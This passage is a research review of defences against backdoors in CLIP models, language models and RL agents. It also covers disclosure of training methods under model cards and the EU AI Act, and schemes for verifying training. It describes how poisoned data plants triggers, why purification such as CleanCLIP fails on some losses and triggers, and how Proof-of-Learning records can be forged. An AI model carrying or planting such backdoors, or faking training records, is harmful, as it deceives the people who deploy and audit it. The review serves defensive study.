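| CC6M, vision transformer as image encoder | −30% | −41% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, fine-tuned on poisoned CC6M | −17% | −33% |

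In every row, purification did more damage to the model trained with the combined loss. In the last two rows, though, CleanCLIP also substantially damaged the models trained with CLIP's loss alone, so using that loss doesn't guarantee that a model can be purified without much damage. Each row compares only one pair of models. The combined-loss models also trained on batches half the size, which could account for some of the gap.

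Peng and colleagues' CLIP experiment suggested that a defender needs to know the loss that gave the model its abilities, but not the loss the attacker used. Both models in the last row got their abilities from OpenAI's training, but the poisoned fine-tuning used different losses and batch sizes. Accuracy fell from about 60% to about 50% in one case and 40% in the other. This suggests that the attacker's loss can matter too, at least for CleanCLIP, unless the batch size explains the difference.

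A real defender would probably get worse results than those in the table, because Verma and colleagues could measure the ASR after every pass and choose the best point to stop. This made little difference for the plain CC6M model, whose accuracy stayed high and ASR stayed low as training went on, so a defender could use the final version. The best version of the combined-loss model appeared partway through, and further training could lower the accuracy and raise the ASR again, so a defender who can't measure the ASR wouldn't know when to stop.

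The combined-loss models were also more sensitive to mistakes in the clean data. With only five poisoned pairs among the 100,000, the plain models kept their accuracy but still had an ASR of 30% to 50%. The combined-loss model trained on CC6M reached an ASR of 5% only by losing about 80% of its accuracy, and no version of the one trained on CC3M had an ASR below 90%.

### Attempts to rescue CleanCLIP

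Verma and colleagues tried several changes on the combined-loss model trained on CC6M:

| Change to the procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| 200,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000 | About 90% of accuracy lost to reach an ASR of 5% |
| Up to 100 passes instead of 20 | About 24% of accuracy lost |
| Self-supervised term weighted 2, 4, 6 or 8 times as heavily | No success and no clear trend |
| Strong penalty on the size of the weights, at nine strengths | No success |
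| Shrinking the weights and adding random noise before purification | No success |

The result for more clean data is odd, since extra data should not double the damage from purification. The learning-rate search was coarser in this test, with no values tried between 0.00003 and 0.0001, so it may have missed the best one. Longer training roughly halved the damage, from 45% to 24%. The backdoor can therefore be removed, but a defender would need five times the computing power and the model would still lose a lot of accuracy.

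Verma and colleagues also tested whether CleanCLIP fails because its purification loss is the one the model has already trained on. They added a third term to the purification loss, which assigns each image one of 1,000 labels and trains the image encoder to predict the label with cross-entropy. In one version, the labels came from grouping the images by the model's own vectors. In the other, they came from SigLIP, a much more accurate CLIP-style model. Neither version removed the backdoor successfully. Verma and colleagues conclude that training on the combined loss plants the backdoor more strongly, and that a mismatch between the training and purification losses is not what makes CleanCLIP work.

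This test isn't quite conclusive, because the new loss still contained both of the old terms. Bansal and colleagues had removed backdoors from plain CLIP models by replacing CLIP's loss with cross-entropy, and nobody tried that here. A matching loss might also do little because training changes a model only as far as the change lowers the loss. A model already trained on millions of pairs with a given loss can't lower it much further by training on 100,000 more.

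### What knowing the loss would be worth

These experiments give little support to the idea that purification works best with the original training loss. CleanCLIP did badly on models trained with the combined loss, although it purifies with exactly that loss. Purifying the plain models with CLIP's loss alone, which they were trained on, didn't remove the backdoor either. Only training with CLIP's loss and purifying with the combined loss worked well. Some training losses thus make a backdoor hard for CleanCLIP to remove even when the defender knows exactly which loss was used.

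Knowing the loss could still help a defender decide whether to rely on CleanCLIP. Suppose a supplier says a model was trained with CLIP's plain loss when it was trained with the combined one. The recipient runs CleanCLIP but cannot measure the ASR, so they pick the settings that keep accuracy high. This could well work on a model trained with the plain loss. In the tests on CC6M, however, no version of the combined-loss model had both its original accuracy and a low ASR, so a recipient who chose by accuracy would have kept the backdoor while believing it was gone.

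Verma and colleagues advise developers who train on web data to use CLIP's loss alone and accept slightly lower accuracy, so that they can purify the model later if necessary. They also ask researchers to test new defences on models trained with several losses. Someone who receives a finished model can follow the first recommendation only by choosing among models whose suppliers disclose the loss. The recommendation also assumes that CleanCLIP works reliably on models trained with CLIP's loss alone, but whether it does depends on the trigger.

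### When the trigger is the problem

In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) kept the training loss the same and varied the trigger. They backdoored OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning it with CLIP's plain loss on 400,000 pairs, 2,000 of them poisoned, then purified it with 250,000 clean pairs. Most earlier tests had used random noise as the trigger, either in a small patch or spread faintly over the whole image. Singh and colleagues instead used regular patterns such as coloured stripes, pale triangles or the word "Watermarked". The table shows the ASR on ImageNet for one version of CLIP, with their own defence, PAR, in the last column. Both defences lowered accuracy from about 57% to about 53%.

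| Trigger | No defence | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Faint noise over the image | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Faint stripes over the image | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% |
| Faint triangles over the image | 85.7% | 48.7% | 10.3% |
| "Watermarked" in red text | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% |

CleanCLIP was much less effective against stripe and text triggers than against noise, even though the model was trained with the plain loss that is supposed to suit CleanCLIP. Singh and colleagues attribute this to its self-supervised term, which uses altered copies of images. The alterations distort images heavily in ways that probably resemble random noise, so the model learns to ignore noise, but stripes and text survive them. When they added stripes to the alterations, the attack success rate for faint stripes fell from 61.8%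 to 0.1%, but for the text trigger it fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%. A defender using this fix would therefore have to guess the type of pattern in advance.

Singh and colleagues also raised the weight of the self-supervised term as high as 1,000 against the striped patch, but the ASR hardly changed and accuracy fell. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00003 reduced the ASR from 62% to 17%, but it also reduced accuracy from 53.0% to 49.8%. They infer that CleanCLIP removes this backdoor only by moving the weights far from their original values, which worsens the model's normal performance.

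PAR does this on purpose. It stands for "perturb and recover", and it minimises

L_PAR = L_CLIP − L_PERT

L_PERT = ½ · ( 1[S_img ≤ τ] · S_img + 1[S_txt ≤ τ] · S_txt )

S_img is the average squared distance between the current model's vectors and the original backdoored model's vectors for the same clean images, and S_txt is the same measure for captions. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. All the vectors have length one, so the squared distance is 0 for identical vectors, 2 for vectors at right angles and 4 for opposite ones. Subtracting L_PERT therefore pushes the model away from its backdoored state until the distance passes the limit τ, which Singh and colleagues set at 2.15. After that, only CLIP's loss affects training, and it restores the match between images and captions.

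PAR makes no assumption about the trigger, but it uses the model's training loss to recover accuracy, and its settings may also depend on that loss. For SigLIP, whose loss works on a different scale, Singh and colleagues raised τ to 3.4, which they say is probably not the best value. The attack success rate on SigLIP was still lower after PAR than after CleanCLIP, by 57 points for the text trigger and 20 for the striped patch.

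A recipient who finds that CleanCLIP has failed could not tell from the failure alone whether the trigger or the training loss caused it. Verma and colleagues varied the loss but always used a noise patch, while Singh and colleagues varied the trigger but kept CLIP's loss except in the SigLIP test. Neither team tried a striped trigger on a combined-loss model, where the two difficulties might add up, and PAR has not been tested on any combined-loss model.

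Other details of the set-up can matter just as much. On a CLIP model with a vision transformer, CleanCLIP left an ASR of 15% for faint stripes and 91% for faint triangles, compared with 62% and 49% in the table. On the same model, PAR's ASR for the striped patch fell from 50% to 16% when Singh and colleagues used computer-generated pairs instead of real ones, though accuracy also fell by about four points. Poor tuning can also make a defence look worse than it is. The researchers who designed one attack on CLIP had reported that CleanCLIP left an ASR of 90%. Singh and colleagues reduced it to 40% with better settings and almost the same accuracy.

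### Moving a defence to another kind of training

A larger mistake would be to use a defence designed for an entirely different kind of training. Defences for image classifiers often flip or recolour the clean images, which is harmless when the label is just "dog". But CLIP trains on captions, and either change would make a caption like "a brown dog to the left of a red car" false. Singh and colleagues point out that training on these mismatched pairs can damage CLIP's normal performance. Some classifier defences also add layers to the network, which would change the vectors that other software expects from CLIP.

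Classifier defences did poorly in the few direct tests on other kinds of model. When Peng and colleagues compared defences on a SimCLR encoder, two that were designed for labelled data removed most of the backdoor but also cut accuracy by more than half. BPO, a defence for image classifiers, did not remove the backdoor when researchers adapted it to a retrieval model. In both cases, the defence differed from a suitable one in more than its loss function, so the failures can't be attributed to the loss function alone.

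A defence can also suit the training loss but be designed for the wrong stage. RoCLIP and SafeCLIP protect a CLIP model while it trains from scratch on poisoned data. Singh and colleagues adapted both to fine-tune a model that already had a backdoor. RoCLIP did well against faint noise, but it reduced accuracy by about ten points and left an ASR of 82% for the striped patch. Against faint stripes, SafeCLIP ended with 39% accuracy and an ASR of 41%, compared with 53.5% and 0.1% for PAR. Singh and colleagues found SafeCLIP hard to adapt, and its designers might have managed better. Still, a defender who knew the loss and chose a published defence for it could easily have picked one of these two.

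### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

*UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) mainly presents an attack on agents trained by reinforcement learning, but it also tests two defences. The attacker tampers with the agent's recorded experience to reward a particular action, such as a sharp turn by a driving agent, whenever the trigger appears.

The defender in these tests knew the training method completely. In one test, the defender continued the agent's normal training with the same settings, for one million steps in a game about swinging a jointed arm above a line and five million in a game about balancing a pendulum. The agent still played well and the attack success rate gradually fell, but the backdoor did not disappear. Continuing the original training had much the same weakness for CLIP.

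The other test used super-fine-tuning, which repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate. It removes backdoors from models trained on fixed datasets more effectively than ordinary fine-tuning does. With the game-playing agents, the ASR fell faster at first but ended up higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. Normal play got much worse and did not recover. Ma and colleagues blame the changes in learning rate, since performance in reinforcement learning already fluctuates a lot during training. A likely reason is that an agent produces its own training data by playing, so after a bad update it also learns from bad games.

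These tests cover only two simple games, and the defender always used the correct loss function. The mistake was assuming that a learning-rate schedule suited to one kind of training would work for another. A recipient could make that mistake even with an accurate training record.

### Which combinations researchers have tested

The next two tables set the loss that planted the backdoor against the loss that the defender used. "Not tested" means that none of these papers tried the combination. For image models:

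| Backdoor planted with | Purified with cross-entropy | Self-supervised loss alone | CLIP's loss | CLIP's loss and self-supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Removed (Peng and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Self-supervised loss | Mostly removed, with most of the accuracy (two older defences, tested by Peng and colleagues) | Removed (Peng and colleagues) | Removed from a CLIP model (Peng and colleagues) | Not tested |
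| CLIP's loss | Removed, but the model loses other abilities (Bansal and colleagues) | Removed, with much accuracy lost (Bansal and colleagues; Verma and colleagues) | Not removed by the loss alone (Bansal and colleagues; Verma and colleagues); often removed by PAR (Singh and colleagues) | Mostly removed for noise triggers (Bansal and colleagues; Verma and colleagues), often not for patterns (Singh and colleagues) |
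| CLIP's loss and self-supervised loss | Not tested, except as an added term, which failed (Verma and colleagues) | Much accuracy lost (Verma and colleagues) | Much accuracy lost (Verma and colleagues) | Much accuracy lost (Verma and colleagues) |

And for language models and game-playing agents:

| Backdoor planted with | Purified with next-token loss on examples | Purified with preference training or reinforcement learning |
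|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss on examples | Often survives clean examples alone (*Sleeper Agents*; Li and colleagues); mostly removed by planting known backdoors (Li and Kim; Iwahana and colleagues; Lin and colleagues) | Not removed (*Sleeper Agents*; Li and colleagues) |
| Human-feedback training | Mostly removed (Lin and colleagues) | Not tested |
| Direct edits to the weights | Mostly removed (Lin and colleagues) | Not tested |
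| Tampered rewards in a game | Not tested | Reduced but not removed (Ma and colleagues) |

Some of the empty cells matter little. For example, nobody would purify an ordinary classifier with CLIP's loss, because that loss needs captions. Others are situations a recipient could face, such as giving more preference training to a chat model whose backdoor came from preference training.

Continuing to train a model with the same loss the attacker used is not enough to remove a backdoor. This failed for plain CLIP models, combined-loss CLIP models, game-playing agents and often for language models. Matching the loss is also not always necessary, since Peng et al. and Lin et al. removed backdoors with a loss the attacker had not used.

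The methods that succeeded with a matching loss all did something besides continuing the training. Peng and colleagues' method passes through a part of the weight landscape where the backdoor fails, PAR pushes the model's vectors away from their old positions, and the dummy-backdoor method plants a second backdoor and removes it. In the first two, the training loss mainly repairs the damage this does to the model. If successful purification usually works this way, a defender with the wrong loss is more likely to lose accuracy than to keep the backdoor. That would be the better mistake, because a defender can measure accuracy. Peng and colleagues' test of the two older defences on SimCLR fits this pattern. It would be risky to rely on the pattern, though, because a defender who tuned for accuracy on the combined-loss CLIP models would have kept the backdoor.

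A direct test would run one purification method on two copies of the same backdoored model, once with the original training loss and once with a plausible wrong one, keeping the data, trigger and amount of tuning the same. An image encoder of unknown origin would be a good subject because its training method is easy to misjudge. Bansal and colleagues and Verma and colleagues came closest by purifying the same CLIP models with different losses, but they were looking for a loss that works and did not run a method built around the original loss with the wrong one. Peng and colleagues, whose method depends most explicitly on the original loss, report no such test.

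### How often defences face unfamiliar training

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers and recorded the datasets, network designs, attacks and poisoning rates in each, along with what the defender knows about the model and the trigger. They did not record whether a paper varied the training loss, so their review doesn't show how often researchers do this. The narrow range of the tests they did record suggests that it is rare. Most papers use about three datasets and one to three types of network, and over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of small labelled images. Of 160 defences that they sorted by type of data, 140 work on only one type, such as images or text.

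About 58% of the defences were tested against an attacker who knows about the defence. Such tests would be a natural place to vary the training, since the attacker could choose a loss that makes the backdoor harder to remove. In the tests by Verma and colleagues, the attacker could have done this just by adding a self-supervised term that honest developers also use.

Abad and colleagues also ran about 2,800 experiments on image classifiers and found that defences can fail even when the kind of training stays the same. One defence left an attack success rate (ASR) of about 7% on one type of network trained on CIFAR-100 and about 51% on a vision transformer. On ImageNet, only one method kept accuracy high and the ASR near zero, but it acts before training, so a recipient of a finished model could not use it. Several others, including the hypergradient method from 2021, severely reduced accuracy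 on ImageNet regardless of the network. A recipient whose model differs from the tested ones in network, data and training loss therefore has little basis for predicting how well a published defence will work.

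## How much about training is disclosed, required by law or recoverable from the model

To compare a model with the ones in published tests, a recipient has to find out how the supplier trained it. Even if the supplier is honest, the recipient depends mostly on what the supplier chose to publish, because the law entitles recipients to little information and they can recover only part of a model's training history from its weights.

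### What large developers publish

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about the main model each offered in May 2025. Three of the questions concern training methods:

- Does the company disclose every stage of the model's development?
- For each stage it describes, does it give the learning objective, or at least make clear how the stage changed the model?
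- Does it release code that lets others train and run the model?

Roughly half of the companies disclosed their training stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions. Only IBM released the code. These results probably overstate how much useful information defenders get, because a company can pass the question about objectives without naming a loss function. It might pass by clearly stating that it fine-tuned the model on example conversations.

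Purification also requires the weights, which only five of the 13 companies had released for the model in question: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta. Companies that release weights may disclose little else. According to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored 95 out of 100, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. These totals are only a rough guide to disclosure about training, since they also cover matters such as energy use and usage policies.

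IBM's Granite 3.3 and Meta's Llama 4 show how much disclosure can differ between open-weight models. The table uses the index's scores to compare the two models on the things a purification defence can use. "Not disclosed" means the company did not publish enough to pass the index's question.

| Useful to a defender | Granite 3.3 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public |
| Architecture | Detailed description | Detailed description |
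| Parent models, if any | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| All training stages | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Objective of each stage | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Training code | Public | Not public |
| Training data | Enough detail to replicate it | Size disclosed, but not the mix of languages or subjects |

Meta had disclosed the training stages and objectives of an earlier model, but it published no technical report for Llama 4, so a defender would have to guess the losses used in its later stages. The defender could still use the methods of Li and Kim or Iwahana and colleagues, which need only the weights and some example answers. Both companies also publish the pre-trained model separately from the chat model, so a defender could get the earlier weights that Fine-mixing uses for either company's model.

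With a record as full as Granite's, a recipient could in principle retrain the model from scratch instead of purifying it. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run and another $2 million for the later stages and their experiments. Retraining would remove a backdoor edited into the weights, but one that came from poisoned data would probably return. Few recipients would spend millions on retraining when Iwahana and colleagues' defence takes minutes.

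Anthropic described the information as proprietary in answer to 27 of the 100 questions, and Google argued that details of its training data could help people who want to poison it. Google's concern is fair, since an attacker who knows which websites a developer collects also knows where to plant poisoned pages. Disclosing the loss raises a similar concern. Verma and colleagues found that CLIP's combined loss makes a backdoor harder to remove, so an attacker might target developers who use it. But both concerns are about future training. Disclosing a finished model's loss can help an attacker only with the developer's next model, while it could help everyone who has to defend the current one.

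### What model cards contain

Most models on Hugging Face come from smaller suppliers that no index covers. The main documentation for these models is the model card, a page the supplier writes. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about 2 million models on the site, found that 67% had a card and that half of the cards were shorter than about 240 words.

*What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined 32,000 cards. Of those with a completed training section, 39.5% gave settings such as the batch size and optimiser, and 25.1% gave the steps needed to repeat the training. If 25.1% of all cards on the site gave those steps, about 17% of models would come with them, because a third of models have no card. The true share is probably lower, since many cards have no training section. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 cards and identified 11 recurring topics, which included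 architecture, training data and computing requirements but not the training method.

Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) did the most careful check of model cards, in *Model Hubs and Beyond*. They took the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Four people checked 39 items on each model's card and settled disagreements by majority vote.

| Item | Share of models with no information |
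|---|---|
| Training procedure | about 85% |
| Training data | nearly 68% |
| Training settings | about 59% |

For example, on the partly completed card for one popular model, the supplier lists all the training settings and mentions the dataset in the general description, but gives no training procedure. Cards may include settings more often than procedures because training software can add the settings automatically.

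The missing training procedure matters less for these models than you would expect from the percentages, because the models are all classifiers and a defender can assume they were trained with cross-entropy loss. But the defender can't guess a model's earlier history, such as whether the supplier started from an official language model or from a copy that someone had altered.

For other kinds of model, the card's design is part of the problem. Hugging Face's template puts the objective under "technical specifications", which is optional, so a supplier can complete every compulsory item without naming the loss.

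Percentages that count every model equally also make disclosure look worse than it is for a typical user. Kadasi and colleagues found that models with fuller cards tended to have more downloads, with a rank correlation of 0.62. Of the 1,207 sentiment models they found, the top 100 accounted for over 99.99% of downloads. A typical download therefore probably comes with a fuller card than a typical model does, although the correlation is for the whole card and not specifically for the items on training.

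### What EU law requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to produce documentation. Article 53, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires two sets of documents. Providers must give the first, on request, to national authorities and to the AI Office, which supervises these providers for the European Commission. They must make the second available to companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems.

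Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents of the documents for the authorities, and Annex XII lists those of the documents for the companies. The table compares the items that matter for purification, using the current texts in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| Item | Authorities (Annex XI) | Companies using the model (Annex XII) |
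|---|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Type, origin and curation of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Training methods and techniques | Yes | No |
| What the model "is designed to optimise for" | Yes | No |
| Adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning | Only for models with systemic risk | No |

Models with systemic risk are, broadly, the most capable ones, whose failures could do harm on a large scale.

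Under the law, the information about training thus goes to authorities, who do not purify models, and is not guaranteed to the companies that might. The authorities can't freely pass it on, because *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general purpose AI models* includes a duty to keep trade secrets confidential. Even the authorities may not learn the exact loss. A provider could say that it designed the model to optimise for helpful and accurate answers, which is true of most chat models and would not help anyone choose a loss function.

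Annex XII sets only a minimum, so a large customer can ask for the training method in its contract. Annex XII does guarantee information about the kinds of training data, which may help a defender more than the name of the loss. Peng and colleagues knew CLIP's loss but blamed their worst drops in accuracy on unsuitable substitute data. A defender who knew what kinds of data the developer had used could have chosen a better substitute.

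Many of the models that people can purify are exempt from the documentation duty. According to Steptoe's *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI models* (2024), the duty does not apply to a model under a free and open-source licence if the provider publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and usage, unless the model is one with systemic risk. The exemption does not require the provider to publish anything about the training method. So a company that downloads an open model can change its weights but may have no right to the documents, which a company buying access to a closed model would get without being able to change the weights. Providers of open models still have to publish a summary of their training data.

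The exemption depends on the licence, so it doesn't cover every model that people can download. A provider that publishes weights but restricts how people use them may still have to provide the documents.

People who modify a model usually have no such duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. In the example of the small firm, the stranger who trained the technical support adapter would almost certainly not count as one. The Act's duties therefore fall mainly on the large developer of the original model, although the people who modify it later are the most likely to leave no record.

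Providers can show that they comply by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. It includes a standard form that combines the items from both annexes and marks who should receive each one. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing the information. By the end of 2025, seven of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored had signed in full. Of the five that had released weights for their main model, only IBM had signed.

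The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that came into force on 27 July 2026, did not change who receives information about training. The wording on training methods in Osborne Clarke's copy matches the European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024), and Annex XII still has no item on training methods. The Commission can amend both annexes as technology develops, so it could add one to Annex XII without another amending act. Penalties for breaking these rules have applied only since August 2026, too recently for their effect to appear in any of the studies above.

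### Bills of materials

Model cards are free text, which makes them hard to check automatically. An AI bill of materials is a structured record of what went into a model, with set fields such as name, licence and datasets. A company with hundreds of models could search these records for every model with a certain parent model or training method, provided the suppliers had filled in those fields.

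Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an open-source tool to generate records for 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool takes its information from the model's card, files and metadata. These are the fields closest to what a defender needs:

| Field | Share of records that contain it |
|---|---|
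| Information about training | 0% |
| Hyperparameters | 25.4% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Link to a paper | 13.5% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.7% |

None of the checked fields is specifically for the loss or the list of stages. Both would fit best under "information about training", which was empty in every record.

That zero probably results more from the tool than from the suppliers. The field for intended use was also empty in all 97,940 records, yet Kadasi and colleagues found at least some information on direct use in about 15% of the cards they read. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields it fills. The figure for papers is perhaps more useful, because suppliers are most likely to state the loss in a paper. About seven models in eight have no link to one.

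The tool also gives each record a score out of 100, which could mislead a defender. Every record earned 20 points for four fields that only identify its format and version. The average score was 54, although on average the records contained under a fifth of the model-card information that the tool looks for. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. A company that accepted any model with a score above 50 would learn almost nothing from that rule about how the model was trained.

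### What a signature proves

A supplier can attach a digital signature to a model or to its bill of materials. It works like this:

1. The supplier computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight.
2. The supplier signs the hash with a private key that nobody else has.
3. The recipient computes the hash again and uses the supplier's public key to check that it matches the signed one.

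If the check succeeds, the recipient has exactly the file that the key holder signed. This is a good defence against someone who downloads Llama, adds a backdoor and uploads the result under Meta's name, as long as the recipient got the public key from Meta and not from the same page as the file.

The signature is not evidence of how the supplier trained the model. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages would sign the backdoored model in good faith, and the check would succeed. If the signature also covers the bill of materials, it proves that the supplier made the statements in that bill about those weights. This is useful in a dispute, but the statements could still be false or incomplete.

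Signatures also stop matching as soon as anyone changes the file. In the small firm's case, merging the adapters and rounding the weights both produce new files that the original developer never signed. To trace the finished model back to its source, the firm would need a signed record from every person who changed it, stating which file they started from and what they did.

Some newer tools document training as it happens. Erfan and colleagues describe one, AIBoMGen, that records the datasets, software environment and file hashes, then signs the record. This solves most of the problem of honest suppliers forgetting details, but it can't help with models that already exist. Whether such a record would stop a dishonest supplier is a separate question.

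### Working out the parent model

Someone who receives a model without a usable training record can often identify its parent by comparing its weights with those of other models. To narrow down the candidates, they can start with Hugging Face's metadata, which often names a base model, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, which maps families of models such as Qwen1.5-72B and its fine-tuned descendants. If the metadata is missing, the architecture and vocabulary size will rule out most models.

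The recipient can then measure how far the weights θ are from those of each remaining candidate, θ_c:

d = ‖θ − θ_c‖ / ‖θ_c‖

Models from separate training runs have largely unrelated weights. If two sets of weights have the same overall size and are at right angles to each other, d is √2, or about 1.41. Fine-tuning normally moves the weights only a little, so d from a true parent might be 0.01 or 0.05. The gap is large enough that the recipient doesn't need a precise threshold to tell a true parent from an unrelated model.

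A small distance is strong evidence that two models are related, but it doesn't show how. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent will also be close to each other, and d alone doesn't show which model is the parent and which is the child, though upload dates may help. A large distance is weaker evidence that two models are unrelated. A copy with its neurons reordered, like the one in Peng and colleagues' defence, would look unrelated to its parent until the recipient matched up the neurons. If someone made the model by training a new network to imitate the parent's answers, its weights may have no detectable connection with the parent's.

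The parent is probably the most useful thing that a recipient can recover, because Fine-mixing and ProtoPurify both need its weights.

### Working out the training method

Once the recipient has the parent model, they can infer some things about the later training from the change in each weight matrix, ΔW = W − W₀. If a layer did not change, nobody trained it. If someone merged in a rank-16 LoRA adapter, ΔW can have at most 16 independent components, which the recipient can count with singular value decomposition. Ordinary fine-tuning of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix would normally produce far more than 16, up to a maximum of 4,096.

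The number of components in a weight change is ambiguous evidence of how a model was trained. A change with 32 components could come from one adapter of size 32 or from two merged adapters of size 16. Rounding the weights to save space adds small errors everywhere, which can hide the weaker components. The count is also the same whether the adapter's maker used example answers, preference training or poisoned data.

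A recipient can check whether the supplier used a particular loss by computing it on clean data and seeing whether it is unusually low. This test would suit the CLIP models that Verma and colleagues studied, because CleanCLIP did badly on those whose combined training loss included the self-supervised term L_SS. The recipient could compute L_SS on clean images and captions with altered copies of each. If the model could not tell the right copies from the wrong ones, every fraction in the formula would be 1/N, and L_SS would equal log N, or about 4.85 for a batch of 128. A model trained with the combined loss should have a much lower L_SS than a plain CLIP model of similar accuracy, because it was trained to reduce L_SS.

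The recipient would need a few public models of each kind for comparison, since any good CLIP model will do better than chance. A backdoor should not interfere much with the test, because clean images don't contain the trigger. The recipient could run the test with little effort before relying on CleanCLIP, but its error rate is unknown until someone tries it on models whose training they know.

It is harder to work out how a chat model was trained. A recipient who has the parent model and a public set of answers that people have compared can use the parent as the frozen copy and compute the part of the DPO loss that measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answers. A positive average would mean that the model favours those answers more than its parent did. But DPO, reinforcement learning from human ratings and plain fine-tuning on good answers are all meant to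 have this effect, so the result would not show which one the supplier had used. It also would not show the order of the stages, or whether a further stage had changed the model's behaviour on ordinary requests only slightly, as training that plants a backdoor is designed to do.

Someone who can only send prompts to a model has even less to go on, but that person could not purify the model anyway.

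The small firm with the merged support model could use these methods to confirm that the model descends from the official base model and, if it still had the adapter files, to estimate how much of each went into the merge. It would not learn what data the stranger used, or whether the stranger had trained the adapter once or several times.

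## Whether a training record can be trusted when the supplier may be the attacker

The stranger who trained the small firm's adapter could send a full account of the training, including the dataset, the loss function and the number of passes over the data. If the stranger planted a backdoor, the firm has no reason to believe any of it. A digital signature would show only who made the account, and the law probably doesn't require the stranger to provide an account at all. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a claim about training without trusting the person who makes it.

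### Asking several companies to repeat the training

Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, consider a client who has a dataset and a training recipe but rents the computing power. The client knows the training method, having chosen it, but can't see whether the cloud company follows it. Their defence, RTTD, has several companies do the same piece of training and compares the results:

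1. The client picks a main server and divides the training into sub-runs of k steps. The server returns the weights after each one.
2. For m of the sub-runs, the client also sends the starting weights, data and settings to n − 1 other servers.
3. The client measures how differently each pair of returned models behaves.
4. Honest servers' models differ only through randomness in training, so the distances between them form a tight cluster. The client finds this cluster and runs a statistical test of whether the main server belongs in it.

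The client compares two models by hiding parts of some reference images and looking at how each model's predictions change. Comparing the weights directly is less safe, because a malicious server can lower its learning rate and return backdoored weights very close to honestly trained ones.

In the main tests, eight of 16 servers were malicious, and each planted its backdoor in a different way. Over 15 runs, RTTD classified 239 of 240 servers correctly, and its one error was flagging an honest server as malicious. Some attackers knew which reference images the client would use and trained their models to imitate a clean model on them, but RTTD still detected these models.

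The extra computation depends on how much training the client repeats. Repeating m sub-runs of k steps each on n − 1 other servers adds m·k·(n − 1) steps, plus the work of comparing the models. If the whole run has T steps, the chance of catching a server that tampers with only one of them is m·k/T. For example, if a run has 45 sub-runs of 2,000 steps each, repeating nine of them on seven other servers adds 126,000 steps to the original 90,000 and gives a 20% chance of catching the bad step. A single bad step is the worst case for the client, since a backdoor planted in one step would probably fade during the clean training that follows.

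RTTD assumes that the servers don't collude, that the malicious ones plant different backdoors, and that the client knows the minimum share of honest servers. The standard version needs about six honest servers to stay above 95% accuracy. It worked in a small test on text classifiers, but Jia and colleagues know of no suitable way to measure the distance between generative models, so clients can't yet use it for chat models.

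The client also has to arrange all this before training starts, which someone who downloads a finished model can't do. And if the client's own dataset contains poisoned examples, the honest servers will all produce models with the same backdoor, and their results will match.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a scheme for outsourced fine-tuning of language models that needs only one provider and an auditor. The client and the provider fix the specification in advance, and the provider saves checkpoints during training and seals the record afterwards. A public source of random numbers then determines which steps the auditor will rerun, so the provider can't follow the specification on just those steps.

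### Records that someone else can check later

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a record that a trainer makes alone. The trainer saves the weights at intervals, notes which examples each step used, and keeps the settings, including the loss. A verifier starts from the saved weights W_t, repeats k steps to get W′_{t+k}, and accepts that part of the record if

d(W_{t+k}, W′_{t+k}) < δ

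where d is a distance and δ is a tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because the same training steps give slightly different results on different hardware. To save time, the verifier repeats only the largest updates from each pass through the data.

The scheme's main purpose was to settle who owns a stolen model. A thief has the final weights but not the training history, and the designers argued that faking one would take at least as much computation as training. Later that year, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described how to fake one with less computation by inventing the checkpoints and then constructing data that seem to lead from each one to the next.

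Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that a verifier could stop this attack by using shorter intervals between checkpoints. They then built attacks that worked across different settings with a fraction of the computation. These exploit the tolerance δ and the verifier's rule of checking the largest updates, which lets a forger steer the verifier towards steps that will pass. They conclude that nobody can make the scheme provably secure without a better theory of how neural networks train.

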